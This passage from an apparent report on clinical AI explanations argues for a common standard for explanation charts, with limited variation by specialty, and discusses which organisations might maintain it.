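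The argument for separate formats is that clinicians work differently. Specialties differ in the ways described earlier, and Bergomi and colleagues found that ratings of explanation formats also varied with clinicians' expertise and the setting in which they make decisions. Within a specialty, the Australian interviews suggest that junior staff may want detailed explanations as they learn, while senior staff may look at them mainly when the model's output surprises them. But these are differences in preferences and reported needs, and nobody has shown that giving each specialty its preferred format improves its decisions.

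Separate formats are also expensive to test. Ten specialties with 100 participants each would need 1,000 clinicians for the comprehension test alone.

The most practical standard would set the same basic rules for every chart and allow specialties limited variation. Every chart would use the same scale, direction and colours, name its reference group, and mark missing or old results in the same way. Specialties could choose how to group features, whether to show trends and how much text to add. An intensive care display might show lactate over six hours, while a psychiatric one might group words from an interview into symptoms. Teams would test any variation that could change how readers interpret the numbers.

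### Who could maintain a standard

No single organisation is well placed to maintain all of this. The CLIX-M group could continue to develop its checklist and use the planned Delphi process to bring in other countries and specialties. The EQUATOR Network can help researchers find the current version, but its library entry records only what the checklist's developers say it covers.

Medical colleges could take responsibility for the common display, together with machine-learning researchers, nurses and specialists in how people use equipment. A technical standards body could maintain the definitions of methods, reference groups and scales, and publish test cases with known answers. The table of eight risks could be one test case, because any software that calculates interventional SHAP values from it should return 17, 9 and 4.

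Developers should help write the standard, since they know what their software can do, but they shouldn't control the pass marks for their own products. Regulators could refer to the standard without making one explanation method compulsory. Each hospital would still maintain its own specification, because model versions, reference groups and record quality differ between hospitals.
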